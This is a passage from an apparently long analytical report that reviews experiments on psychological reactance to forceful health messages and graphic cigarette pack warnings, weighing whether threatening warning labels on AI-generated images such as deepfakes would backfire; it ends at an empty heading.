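In the vaccination experiment, participants saw a post attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with either a polite request or the sentence "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" Some versions also contained a joke. Without the joke, the forceful sentence raised perceived threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of threat went with 0.47 more units of reactance, and each unit of reactance went with a 0.54-point less favourable attitude to the vaccine. Multiplying these three figures gives a loss of 0.24 points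 on the seven-point attitude scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.48), or about 0.17 SD.

That figure is an estimate of how much the forceful sentence weakened the message through reactance alone. It excludes any benefit of the sentence, such as making vaccination seem urgent, so it supports only the weaker reading of step 2 in the argument from cigarette warnings, which is that reactance reduces a message's effect.

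Because the experimenters assigned the wording at random, they know it caused the difference in perceived threat. The link between reactance and attitude is less certain, because it is only a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people. Someone who already distrusted vaccines would probably have resented the post and rated the vaccine poorly, even if the resentment had no effect on that rating.

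Most of the evidence also concerns commands, which AI labels rarely contain. Ma and colleagues listed the features that made health messages threatening to freedom, including "must" and "have to", sweeping assertions, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. "Danger: deepfake" is alarming, but it has none of the obvious features and, at least on its face, leaves viewers free to think what they like. "Do NOT believe or share this!" would be much more like the messages in these studies.

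Pictures and design can also put pressure on people without words. Bünzli and colleagues ran two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, in which they changed only the images and kept the text constant. People perceived more threat to their freedom when the speaker was shown from below and seemed to loom over them, when the speaker looked angry instead of happy, and when the appeal showed a crossed-out picture of cars beside a ticked picture of a train. These images also made the appeals less persuasive. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but the forceful images did not affect them more. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* cites an experiment in which colours other than red reduced reactance, mainly when the wording was forceful. A red sign with mild wording may therefore provoke less reactance than its colour suggests.

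### Telling reactance from similar responses

Reactance is one of several ways to resist a message. *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* (Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang, 2018) lists eight other forms of resistance or closely related reactions, with survey items for each. They include trying not to think about the danger, deciding that nothing can be done, denying that the risk applies to oneself, dwelling on the pleasures of the risky habit and calling the warning exaggerated. In surveys of 849 people about Ebola and 311 about tanning beds, people who reported one reaction tended to report others, but the reactions were not all one kind of defensiveness. A high score for "resistance" may therefore combine quite different responses.

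Disbelief is the easiest response to mistake for reactance, since both produce counterarguments. People can reject a claim because they think it is false, and they may be right. Dillard and colleagues left denial out of their Ebola survey because "There is virtually no chance that I will contract Ebola" was accurate for most people in the United States in 2014. Similarly, if a viewer lives beside a bridge and can see that it has collapsed, they have good reason to reject a "deepfake" label on a genuine photograph of it.

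Annoyance is harder to separate from reactance, because "annoyed" and "irritated" are two of the four standard anger items. Reactance is distinguished by the cause of the annoyance, and only the questions about perceived threat measure that cause. Reactance differs from fear because the viewer objects to the label's pressure rather than worrying about the harm.

Inattention is close to the opposite of reactance. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of nutrition advice, describes reactance as going beyond passively ignoring a message. A viewer who never noticed the label has no reason to be angry at it and so will score zero on every reactance item, as will one who read it and agreed. Researchers can tell these two viewers apart by asking what the label said.

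### Four viewers of the same label

Four people who respond badly to a label on the bridge picture answer the standard items in different patterns. The first three see the red sign, and the fourth sees a screen that covers the picture.

| Viewer | "I felt annoyed" | "My thoughts were negative" | "It tried to make a decision for me" | Reactance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the sign ugly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
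| Thinks the sign is mistaken | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Feels told what to think | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks because the picture is hidden | Perhaps | Perhaps | Depends on the motive | Only if the click asserts a freedom |

A viewer who finds a warning sign ugly would score high on the usual measure of reactance because they would report both anger and negative thoughts. A better-looking sign with the same message would satisfy them.

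A viewer who thinks the label is mistaken would stop objecting if the platform proved it correct. But people can also restore a threatened freedom by finding fault with the message, so a viewer may call the label wrong out of resentment. A high score for perceived threat would suggest resentment, and a low score would suggest that the viewer simply disagrees.

Reactance is clearest in a viewer who feels told what to think. This viewer may even agree that the picture is fake, but objects to the platform deciding at all, so better design or more evidence may not help.

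Clicking through the warning screen is the most ambiguous response. It is the obvious way to restore the freedom to look, and "forbidden fruit" experiments test whether restrictions make content more attractive. But people also click because they are curious or want to check the warning. A survey item on perceived threat would help distinguish these motives, as would a comparison with a neutral screen that says only "Tap to load". If just as many people tap through the neutral screen, the warning has not provoked the clicks.

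### Dislike that changes nothing

The main weakness of the measures is that they register dislike of a message regardless of what caused the dislike or whether it has any effect. Kim, Levine and Allen (2017) found that messages with a poor argument and messages with a personal insult both produced anger and negative thoughts in the same intertwined pattern as a threat to freedom. The pattern that supports the intertwined model is therefore not evidence that a message threatened freedom.

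The joke in the vaccination experiment had a similar effect. It told readers that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. Readers who found it funny showed less reactance, but apart from that, the joke raised reactance scores through something other than perceived threat. According to *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, this was probably because the joke seemed flippant and disrespectful.

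Asking about perceived threat helps, but the questions can be too broad. Bünzli and colleagues, for example, used the item "The campaign image tried to manipulate me". A viewer might agree with a similar statement about the red sign because the sign looks like clickbait. Some instruments also merge the theory's parts into one score, as the Reactance to Health Warnings Scale does with anger, perceived threat and counterarguing.

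A label can also work even when viewers score high on reactance. In the three-group experiment on the bridge picture, suppose viewers of the red sign rate themselves one point more irritated than viewers of the plain label, and more of them call their label manipulative. Suppose also that average belief in the collapse is 40 in both groups and 50 in the group with no label. A researcher who measured only irritation might report that the red sign had backfired, even though it reduced belief as much as the plain label did.

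## Whether graphic cigarette warnings provoke reactance

The case against threatening AI labels starts from the claim that graphic cigarette warnings provoke reactance. These warnings, which tobacco researchers usually call pictorial warnings, add an image, often of disease or injury, to text. In most experiments, people who see a pictorial warning score higher on measures of reactance than people who see only text. It is less certain how much of that difference is resentment at being pushed rather than dislike of an unpleasant photograph.

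### What the pooled experiments found

Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, conducted the first meta-analysis of these experiments. They searched seven databases in April 2013, screened almost 8,500 references and kept 37 studies from 16 countries, with 48 separate samples and 33,613 participants. They included only experiments on cigarette pack warnings that reported results for both pictorial and text-only versions. This excluded surveys about warnings people had already seen in daily life. Such surveys are hard to interpret because governments often introduce pictures together with other tobacco policies.

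Pictures did better than text on 12 of the 17 outcomes and worse on only one, reactance. They attracted more attention (d = 0.79) and provoked more negative emotion, such as fear or disgust (0.54). People also found them slightly more credible (0.15) and reported stronger intentions to quit (0.54). The other four outcomes showed no detectable difference, including how well people remembered the text and how likely they thought smoking was to harm them.

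In the meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues, pictorial warnings raised reactance by half a standard deviation compared with text-only warnings. The reported effect is negative (−0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.30) because they gave a positive sign to any difference that should help people avoid smoking, and so coded this outcome as "lower psychological reactance". If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw a picture reported more reactance than about 69% of those who saw only text. Noar and colleagues assumed in their coding that reactance is harmful, but they did not test this.

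The figure of 0.50 averages only four results, and they differed greatly. A statistic called Q measures this disagreement, based on how far the results lie from their average. If all four had estimated the same true effect, Q would have been about 3, one less than the number of results, but it was 61. The share of the variation that chance doesn't explain, written I², was therefore (61 − 3)/61, or 95%. The studies must have differed in ways that affected their results, perhaps in their pictures, participants or questions, and a new experiment could find a much larger effect or hardly any.

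The design of the wider set of studies also limits what the averages show. All but one study questioned people immediately after they saw the warnings, and most showed each warning only once. Only 16 of the 37 studies used the same words in the pictorial and text-only versions. Another 16 changed the words as well, so their results may partly reflect the wording.

### Anger, counterarguments and perceived pressure

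The pooled studies of reactance mostly measured anger and largely ignored negative thoughts. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reactance to Health Warnings Scale* that an Australian experiment with 250 adult smokers had the same limitation. In that experiment, reported in *Does exposure to cigarette health warnings elicit psychological reactance in smokers?*, Erceg-Hurn and Steed (2011) showed smokers either graphic or text-only warnings. The text-only warnings provoked little reactance, but over 80% of those who saw the graphic warnings had at least some, and they were also more likely to have extreme levels.

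The threshold for "some" reactance is low, because a smoker who felt only slightly annoyed would score above zero on a measure of anger. A photograph of a diseased mouth might also annoy people simply because it is disgusting, and a measure of anger would not separate that annoyance from reactance.

LaVoie, Quick and colleagues (2017), in *Are Graphic Cigarette Warning Labels an Effective Message Strategy?*, also measured perceived threat to freedom. They gave 435 young American adults a cigarette packet, half with a graphic image and half without. The image made people feel that their freedom was threatened, and that feeling was associated with more reactance. People who received the image also had more negative thoughts and a worse opinion of the warning's source, which they saw as more domineering.

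However, the participants' anger did not rise, according to Hall and colleagues' account of the experiment. LaVoie nevertheless said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Graphic images may not scare smokers off cigarettes, says study* that the labels make people angry. The participants seem to have responded with counterarguments more than with anger. This fits poorly with the intertwined model, in which the two should rise together.

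All the participants were students, and only 17.5% smoked, so the two groups had about 76 smokers between them. The comparison packets had a text label like the one already in use in the United States, so the two versions may have differed in wording and size as well as in the image.

### The Reactance to Health Warnings Scale

Hall and colleagues designed their scale to capture more kinds of resistance than earlier measures had. They wrote 87 statements covering anger, perceived threat to freedom and counterarguments. They then applied factor analysis to the responses of 510 smokers who had seen pictorial warnings, to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. The final scale has 27 statements in nine groups of three, called factors. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

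The same paper reports an experiment with 1,413 American adults recruited online in May 2014. Each saw an unbranded packet with one of five warnings on its top half, and was randomly assigned to see the warning with an image or the same words without it. The table gives the average scores.

| Factor | Sample statement | Text only | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | "This warning annoys me" | 2.00 | 2.40 |
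| Manipulation | "This warning is trying to manipulate me" | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| Government | "The government shouldn't require warnings like this on packs" | 2.54 | 2.88 |
| Exaggeration | "This warning is misleading" | 1.81 | 2.05 |
| Personal attack (smokers only) | "This warning tells me that I'm stupid" | 2.59 | 2.85 |
| Common knowledge | "I already knew about the harms in this warning" | 4.35 | 4.13 |
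| Self-relevance (smokers only) | "This warning is not relevant to me" | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| Derogation | "This warning is pointless" | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Discounting (smokers only) | "I'll quit long before I suffer the health effect in this warning" | 3.20 | 3.25 |

Pictures raised the first five factors and made no detectable difference to the last three. In this scale, "discounting" means that smokers treat the harm as too distant to worry about.

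Scores on the manipulation factor increased most, by about 0.55 SD, compared with about 0.35 SD for anger. This factor includes the statement "This warning is trying to boss me around" and comes closest to measuring perceived threat to freedom. The experiment is therefore better evidence of reactance than one that measured only annoyance.

Even among people who saw a picture, though, the average score on each of the five factors that rose stayed below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The typical participant did not feel angry or manipulated, and pictures only made people disagree less firmly with statements expressing those feelings. A minority may still have felt strongly, which an average would not show.

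People who saw text-only warnings agreed more strongly that they had heard it all before than people who saw pictures did. This sounds more like boredom than a defence of freedom, and including that response in a total reactance score would make pictures look less provocative than they were.

Smokers also rated how much the warning would make them want to quit if it were on their own packets. Pictorial warnings averaged 2.40 and text-only ones 2.09, a difference of about 0.3 SD, although reactance appeared to reduce the pictures' advantage. These ratings are smokers' predictions about themselves, and only 87 smokers saw the text-only version, because the researchers assigned six people to pictures for every one to text. Even so, the warnings that provoked more reactance were also rated more motivating.

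According to reactance theory, people react more strongly when a warning threatens a freedom they value, so adding a picture should provoke smokers more than nonsmokers. Smokers did score higher overall, averaging 2.72 for anger against 2.07 for nonsmokers, but adding a picture had no detectably larger effect on them. The small number of smokers in the text-only group may have hidden a difference. Nonsmokers may also have been defending some other freedom, such as making up their own minds without government pressure, or the scale may partly measure dislike of gruesome pictures.

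### Picture, gore, command or lost branding

A pictorial warning may provoke people simply because it contains an image, or because the image is gruesome. People may also resent being told to quit, or miss the brand design that the warning covers. A study that compares a new pictorial warning with an old text warning can change all four of these factors at once.

Hall and colleagues' experiment rules out two of these explanations for its own results. Both groups read the same words, so a command to quit could not have caused the difference between them. Both also saw an unbranded packet, so neither group lost more of the design. The image must have caused the difference. But all five images showed the health consequences of smoking, so the experiment cannot show whether a milder picture would have had the same effect.

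Researchers can isolate the effect of gore by comparing two pictures of the same disease. *The influence of threatening visual warnings on tobacco packaging*, an experiment on smokers, used close-ups, such as one of a gangrenous foot, as highly threatening images. Its moderately threatening images were wide-angle photographs, including one of a man in a wheelchair who had lost a leg to gangrene. The experiment also varied image size (40% or 75%) and whether the packet was branded or plain. The eight combinations let researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately and check, for example, whether gore matters more when the image is large.

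That experiment recorded electrical activity in the skin, which rises with emotional arousal, and in facial muscles, which indicates whether the emotion is pleasant. Neither signal can distinguish a smoker who feels disgusted from one who feels pushed around. The distinction matters because the most upsetting message need not be the one people resist most. *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes* compared four messages, and the one about formaldehyde provoked the most negative emotion but no more reactance than two of the others. A message called "Big tobacco" provoked the most reactance. The messages differed in many respects, so the comparison doesn't identify what caused the reactance.

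Pictures can also provoke reactance without being gruesome. Bünzli and colleagues excluded gruesome images from their climate experiments because smoking studies had already covered them, but pictures of an angry face or a speaker looming over the viewer still made people feel less free. Both kinds of picture seemed to press the viewer towards a choice. A photograph of a diseased lung might do the same by implying "stop smoking", even if the words beside it only state a fact.

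To test the effect of the command, researchers could show people a warning with or without a picture, worded either "You must quit now" or "You could consider quitting". If the picture provoked reactance only alongside "must", the pressure would come from combining the picture with the command. The wording would probably matter, since people often find "you must" more threatening than "you may", according to *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ-donation campaigns.

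*Message Received?* (Correa, 2018) came close to this design by crossing pictures with wording that stressed either the harms of smoking (loss-framed) or the benefits of quitting (gain-framed). Sixty-two daily smokers saw all four combinations. Correa expected the pictures to raise reactance but found no statistically significant increase. The pictures did reduce cravings and increase motivation to quit. Because every smoker saw both pictures and text, the study would probably have detected an increase in reactance as large as Noar and colleagues' average of half a standard deviation, though seeing one version could have affected reactions to the next.

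Separating the effect of a graphic warning from the effect of losing the branding requires a packet that has neither a picture nor a brand. Stone, Strong and colleagues (2021) included one in *The Role of Affective Reactivity Induced by Cigarette Packaging*. They asked 324 American daily smokers to handle five packets and say aloud what they thought. Three of the packets were plain with graphic warnings, one was blank, and one was the smoker's usual branded packet. Comparing the branded and blank packets shows the effect of removing the brand, and comparing the blank and graphic packets shows the effect of adding the warning.

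In a Turkish experiment by Caner and colleagues, summarised in the review *Plain Packaging*, 623 university students who had smoked saw packets that combined old or new graphic warnings with branded or plain designs. Stronger warnings raised negative emotion by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and plain packaging raised it by 0.48. Both also made students more inclined to avoid the packet, by 0.42 and 0.46 points respectively. These outcomes are not reactance, since someone may avoid a packet out of fear or disgust, but they suggest that smokers can respond badly to a packet's design as well as to its warning. Researchers who replace a branded packet with a pictorial warning could therefore attribute irritation to the picture when the missing logo caused it.

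### Young people and long exposure

Graphic warnings do not always provoke reactance. *Impact of tobacco-pack pictorial warnings on youth and young adults*, a systematic review of experiments, found that pictures provoked more negative emotion than text or control warnings in most of the studies that measured it. Only one study in the review measured reactance, and it found no significant difference. One null result is weak evidence that graphic warnings don't provoke reactance in young people, but, like Correa's result, it is consistent with the wide variation in the meta-analysis.

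Novelty may also have inflated the American results. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a rule in March 2020 requiring 11 new warnings with colour images, but tobacco industry lawsuits were still delaying it in May 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Health Warnings* (2026). The Americans in these experiments were therefore judging a kind of warning their country had never put into general use, and some of their irritation might have faded as they got used to it.

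*Managing Fear Responses*, an interview study of New Zealand smokers conducted five years after the country introduced plain packaging, found reactance in only a minority of participants, who felt aggrieved. One asked of the pictures, "why aren't you putting fat people on food?" Another described friends who laughed and compared the pictures on their packets. The study interprets such jokes as a way of reasserting freedom, but they could also mean that the pictures no longer shocked the friends after years of exposure. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, or how common either response is among smokers in general.

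Hall and colleagues put pictorial warnings on the packets of 46 smokers in North Carolina and questioned them repeatedly over four weeks. Reactance did not build up during that time. Average anger fell from 2.04 to 1.96, and the other eight factors also fell slightly. All of the smokers received pictures, so the study cannot show whether reactance to text warnings would have followed the same course.

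## Whether reactance makes graphic cigarette warnings fail

Pictures on cigarette packets raise reactance by about half a standard deviation on average. The second step of the case against threatening AI labels is that this reactance weakens the warnings. For the case to hold, it must weaken them enough that a graphic warning does worse than a milder one. Researchers can test this without measuring reactance. They give some smokers packets with pictures and others packets with text, then compare how many in each group try to quit. The result for the picture group already includes any harm from reactance.

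### A trial on smokers' own packets

In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California to pictorial or text warnings for four weeks. The smokers brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to each weekly visit, and staff stuck the assigned warning on the packets while the smokers filled in a survey.

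The 1,071 smokers in the picture group had a photograph and a text warning on the top half of the front and back of each packet. The 1,078 in the text group had one of the small warnings that American packets have carried on the side since 1985. Someone who smokes a packet a day might see the warning about 600 times in a month, which is much closer to ordinary life than seeing it once on a screen.

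| Outcome at four weeks | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit, for at least a day | 34% | 40% |
| Had not smoked for at least seven days | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Intention to quit (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Times they passed up a cigarette in the past week | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Conversations about quitting in the past week | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Fear caused by the warning (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 |

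The pictures did detectably better on every outcome in the table except the last. They produced about one extra quit attempt for every 17 smokers. The odds of an attempt (the share who tried divided by the share who didn't) were 1.29 times as high with pictures (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.54). The share who lasted a week without cigarettes was 1.9 percentage points higher with pictures, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.7, so the true gain could be close to zero.

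The trial did not isolate the effect of the pictures, because the pictorial warnings were also larger, more prominent and worded differently. A large text warning on the front might have done as well. But a larger, more prominent warning also gives smokers more to resent, and the pictorial warnings still outperformed the milder ones. The researchers had also removed a telephone number for help with quitting, because the tobacco industry had challenged it in court. The smokers therefore saw a threat without advice on what to do about it, the combination most likely to fail according to theories of fear appeals.

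A more serious weakness is that the smokers reported their own behaviour. Those with pictures on their packets may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and claimed attempts to quit that they had not made. People who volunteer for such a trial may also be keener to quit than most smokers, and the pictures might have less effect on smokers who do not want to stop.

### How a warning can provoke reactance and still work

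A graphic warning can affect smokers' intention to quit in several ways at once, and one effect can work against the others. Statisticians call this suppression. The picture makes some smokers resentful, which lowers their intention to quit, while fear or attention raises it. The warning's overall effect is the sum of all these effects.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pictorial warning raises reactance by 0.50 SD and that each SD of reactance lowers the intention to quit by 0.20 SD. Reactance then lowers intention by 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.10 SD. If the picture raises intention by 0.30 SD through other routes, the net gain is 0.20 SD. The table shows the results when reactance is more damaging and everything else stays the same.

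| Change in intention for each SD of reactance | Loss through reactance | Gain through other routes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| −0.80 | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Reactance cancels the warning's benefit only when the slope in the first column reaches −0.60, and the warning backfires only if the slope is more negative than that. In all three rows, however, a survey could find that resentful smokers are less inclined to quit, so a researcher cannot determine which row is true from that correlation alone.

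Even in the first row, reactance reduces the gain from 0.30 to 0.20. Designers may find it hard to remove reactance without also making the warning less frightening, if the same features annoy and frighten smokers.

### Fear and resentment in the same trial

Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2018), in *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk*, estimated these routes from the Brewer trial. Right after first seeing their assigned warning, the smokers rated how scared, regretful, on edge, disgusted and sad it made them. They also rated three statements about reactance: that the warning was annoying, that it was trying to manipulate them, and that it overstated the health effect. The researchers related these answers to the smokers' quit intentions four weeks later.

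Pictures raised negative emotion by 0.40 in the study's standardised units, and each unit of negative emotion went with 0.41 more intention to quit, so this route contributed about +0.16 (0.40 × 0.41). Pictures raised reactance by 0.25, and each unit of reactance went with 0.17 less intention, a contribution of about −0.04. Two smaller routes through the perceived risk of smoking contributed +0.02 and −0.01. The route through negative emotion was therefore about four times as large as the one through reactance. *Understanding the Role of Reactance to Pictorial Warnings on Cigarette Packs* (Hall, 2017), an earlier dissertation on the same trial, reported larger contributions from emotion (+0.25) and reactance (−0.06), in about the same ratio.

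Because the picture and text groups were almost equal in size, doubling these coefficients gives the difference between the groups in SDs. Pictures therefore raised reactance by about 0.5 SD, the same as the average in the earlier meta-analysis. Reactance lowered intention to quit by about 0.1 SD, but pictures still raised it by about 0.17 SD overall compared with text. These results are fairly close to the illustrative example. On these figures, reactance would have cancelled the benefit only if its slope had been about −0.55, roughly two and a half times as steep as the estimate.

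Fear, guilt, disgust, anxiety and sadness were all associated with stronger intentions to quit, while reactance, which includes anger, was associated with weaker ones. Reactance was almost unrelated to those other feelings (r = 0.03), so the smokers most upset by the pictures were no more likely than others to resent them. An experiment that measured only whether people disliked a warning would therefore combine two responses with opposite links to quitting intentions.

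The effects through emotion and reactance nearly cancelled for one outcome, perceived risk. Pictures left it unchanged overall, although negative emotion was associated with seeing smoking as riskier and reactance with seeing it as less risky. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives about +0.12 through emotion and −0.09 through reactance. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may explain why pictorial warnings rarely change smokers' beliefs about risk. Another explanation is that smokers already know the risks. Before the trial, participants rated the severity of smoking-related disease at 3.7 on a four-point scale, which left little room for an increase.

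All these estimates are weakened by the second link in each chain, which is only a correlation, as it was in the vaccination experiment. Smokers who have no intention of quitting may find a warning annoying for that reason, in which case the figures exaggerate the harm from reactance. Smokers who already want to quit may be more easily frightened, which would exaggerate the benefit of fear. The four routes add up to +0.13, while the overall difference between the groups was only +0.086. That gap may reflect such an error, or another harmful response that the model left out. Either way, the overall difference doesn't depend on the model, because it compares randomly assigned groups.

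*Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) looked for the psychological mechanisms behind this effect. The university's public-health school summarised the findings in *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, which adds that the pictures are memorable. Softening the pictures to avoid offence could therefore remove what makes them work.

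### Annoyed smokers in four countries

A month-long trial may be too short for resentment to weaken the warnings' effect. Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months for a year. The first three countries had pictorial warnings and the United States had only text. Participants looked at warnings then used in their country and rated, from 1 to 7, how angry, annoyed and irritated warnings made them. In the next survey they reported whether they had tried to quit.

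Smokers who were angrier at the warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit later, whereas we would expect them to be less likely if reactance made warnings fail. Each extra point of reactance was associated with 4% higher odds of a quit attempt (odds ratio 1.04). This association is weak. If 40% of the calmest smokers tried to quit, it implies that about 46% of the angriest did.

The link shrank to 1.03 after Cho and colleagues adjusted for age, income, nicotine dependence, recent quit attempts and other differences between smokers. It disappeared when they also adjusted for whether smokers had avoided the warnings or passed up a cigarette because of them. They found no sign that reactance did more harm among smokers who doubted they could quit, although the extended parallel process model would lead one to expect it.

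The positive link between reactance and quit attempts may arise because smokers have to engage with a warning before it can annoy them, so it doesn't show that anger helps them quit. Imagine one smoker who never looks at the packet, scores 1 for reactance and never tries to quit. Another reads the warning, worries about it, resents the reminder and scores 5, then tries to quit. Across many such pairs, higher reactance would go with more quit attempts even if the anger itself slightly discouraged people from trying.

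Cho and colleagues interpret reactance as a sign of concern about smoking, and some of the survey results fit this explanation. In the United States, angrier smokers read the warnings more often and thought more about the risks. In every country except Mexico, angrier smokers were more likely to say that a warning had stopped them from having a cigarette. But in Australia and Mexico, reactance was not linked to reading the warnings or thinking about the risks, and in Canada the angrier smokers thought about the risks slightly less. The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the United States, the only country in the survey whose warnings had no pictures.

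The direction of the association also differs between the surveys and the trial, where reactance went with weaker intentions to quit. One likely reason is that the surveys' main measure of reactance covered only anger, while the trial's included the statement that the warning was overblown. Smokers who agree with that statement doubt the danger, which gives them a better reason to keep smoking than irritation does. The surveys also counted attempts to quit, while the trial analysis used intentions. Neither study can show what reactance causes, but both estimates are far from the slope that would cancel a warning's benefit.

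### Looking away and getting used to it

Some smokers cover the warning, put their cigarettes in a case or choose a packet with a less unpleasant picture. In the four-country surveys, smokers reported avoiding warnings in 30% of responses, ranging from 21% in the United States to 40% in Mexico. Pictures also increased avoidance in the Brewer trial, according to Tobacco Asia's *Why smokers avoid pack warnings*. In a second trial, with 719 smokers, messages about toxic chemicals in smoke led to more avoidance than messages about littering. The researchers attributed this to fear, disgust and similar emotions, so avoidance may result from fear control as much as from reactance.

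Smokers who avoided the warnings were more likely to try to quit. In the surveys, 59% of them made an attempt in the following months, compared with 36% of other smokers, and their odds were still 1.63 times as high after adjustment. Two earlier studies that Cho and colleagues cite found that avoiders were about as likely to quit as anyone else. Trying to suppress a thought often brings it back, and people who hide a photograph of a diseased lung have already seen it and been disturbed by it. As with anger, concern about smoking may explain both the avoidance and the attempts to quit.

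Wear-out differs from reactance. It happens when people see a warning so often that they stop noticing it or feeling anything. In the Brewer trial, the difference in quit attempts had appeared by the second week. The difference in emotional response seems to have faded somewhat. The results in Hall and colleagues' 2018 paper imply a gap of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when smokers first saw the warnings, and the gap at four weeks was 0.64. This comparison is rough because the two surveys may not have used identical questions.

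Brewer and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which some effects of warnings partly wore off over time. Their own trial compared new pictures with text warnings that American smokers had been seeing for three decades. Some of the pictures' advantage may therefore have come from novelty, and that part would fade under a permanent policy.

### Trials in which pictures did little

In a longer trial, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) found no change in smoking (*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*). They recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, the smokers bought cigarettes through the study in their usual packets, in blank packets or in packets with Australian warnings, which included pictures of a gangrenous foot and throat cancer.

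Smokers with the graphic packets thought about quitting more often than those with their usual packets, by 0.55 SD, and liked their cigarettes less, by 0.46 SD. But daily consumption fell by about two cigarettes in every group, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between groups either. After three months, 5.5% of the graphic group and 4.7% of the usual-packet group had gone 30 days without smoking.

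This trial is the best evidence that graphic warnings can change what smokers think without changing what they do, but it is weaker evidence that the warnings have no effect on quitting. Only 16 people had stopped smoking for 30 days, and the odds ratio for the graphic packets had an interval from 0.32 to 3.79. That includes both a large reduction in the odds of quitting and an almost fourfold increase, and the Brewer trial's estimate of 1.53 for a week without smoking falls well inside it. The interval for cigarettes a day is more informative. At best, it is consistent with the pictures cutting consumption by about two cigarettes a day more than the usual packets did.

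Participants also got about half their cigarettes from outside the study, which weakened the treatment. They probably didn't do this mainly to avoid the pictures, because smokers with blank packets ordered no more from the study than smokers with graphic ones. The trial's published results don't include reactance, so they provide no evidence that it caused the null result. Strong and colleagues' simpler explanation is that wanting to change is rarely enough to overcome an addiction.

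*Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to a case where reactance might have cancelled the benefit. The researchers gave 293 smokers in Philadelphia and Columbus free cigarettes of their own brand for four weeks and analysed data from the 244 who finished. One group had text warnings, another had pictures with the same text, and a third had pictures with longer text saying that every cigarette adds to the danger.

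The pictures made people feel worse about smoking and remember more of the warnings. In a statistical model like the one for the Brewer trial, these feelings were associated with stronger intentions to quit, so the pictures had a positive indirect effect on intentions. Yet intentions were no higher overall, averaging 0.11 on a standardised scale with text, −0.01 with pictures and −0.09 with pictures and longer text. The number of cigarettes smoked didn't differ detectably either.

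Damaging reactance would produce this pattern of a positive route without a net gain. Evans and colleagues named reactance as a possible missing factor, but they did not measure it. Their sample was also small, with about 80 people in each group, so the true effect of adding pictures to text could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 0.4 SD to an increase of nearly 0.2 SD. The Brewer trial's gain of roughly 0.15 SD is just inside that range. The free cigarettes may also have reduced everyone's interest in quitting.

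Smokers found pictures with short text more believable than text alone (6.51 against 6.16 on a seven-point scale), which is evidence against the idea that graphic images make people reject a warning. The longer text is more suggestive of reactance, because adding the sentences about every cigarette lowered the score to 5.99. Smokers may have resented the extra pressure, or they may have doubted that one more cigarette mattered. The smaller print may also have contributed.

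### The people most likely to resist

Graphic warnings could help on average but still have a boomerang effect on a minority of people. In *Effect of Graphic Cigarette Warnings on Smoking Intentions in Young Adults* (2014), Blanton, Snyder and colleagues looked for this effect among 1,169 Americans aged 18 to 24. They randomly assigned participants to see either nine graphic warnings proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or no warnings, and compared the warnings' effects on people with different smoking histories and personalities.

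The benefits appeared only among occasional smokers, those who had smoked on some of the past 30 days. The warnings reduced the intention to smoke in future among the 75 who had smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their lives, and strengthened the intention to quit among the 135 who had smoked more. The researchers detected no effect in the 125 daily smokers, who have most to gain from quitting, or in the 538 people who had never smoked, most of whom had no intention of starting.

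No subgroup showed a boomerang effect. People with high trait reactance, the lasting tendency to resist pressure, responded no differently from others, which is useful evidence because they should be the most likely to react against a graphic warning. But a group of 75 or 125 is too small to rule out a modest boomerang effect or to show that daily smokers get no benefit. The warnings' effect also did not differ significantly between people who had smoked less and more over their lifetimes, so the pattern across subgroups may be partly due to chance.

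The comparison group saw no warnings, so the experiment cannot show whether pictures did better or worse than text. Both groups read that the FDA planned to put pictures on packets, so any resentment of the government's plan would have arisen in both and would not show up in the difference between them.

Which picture a warning uses may matter more than who sees it. In *Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels Are Not Created Equal*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2017) found that graphic labels could increase or decrease smokers' intentions to quit compared with text alone. This is the most direct evidence for the strong version of step 2, but it applies to particular labels and does not establish that reactance was the cause. The Brewer trial used four images that had performed well in an earlier study, so images chosen less carefully could do worse.

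### The net effect

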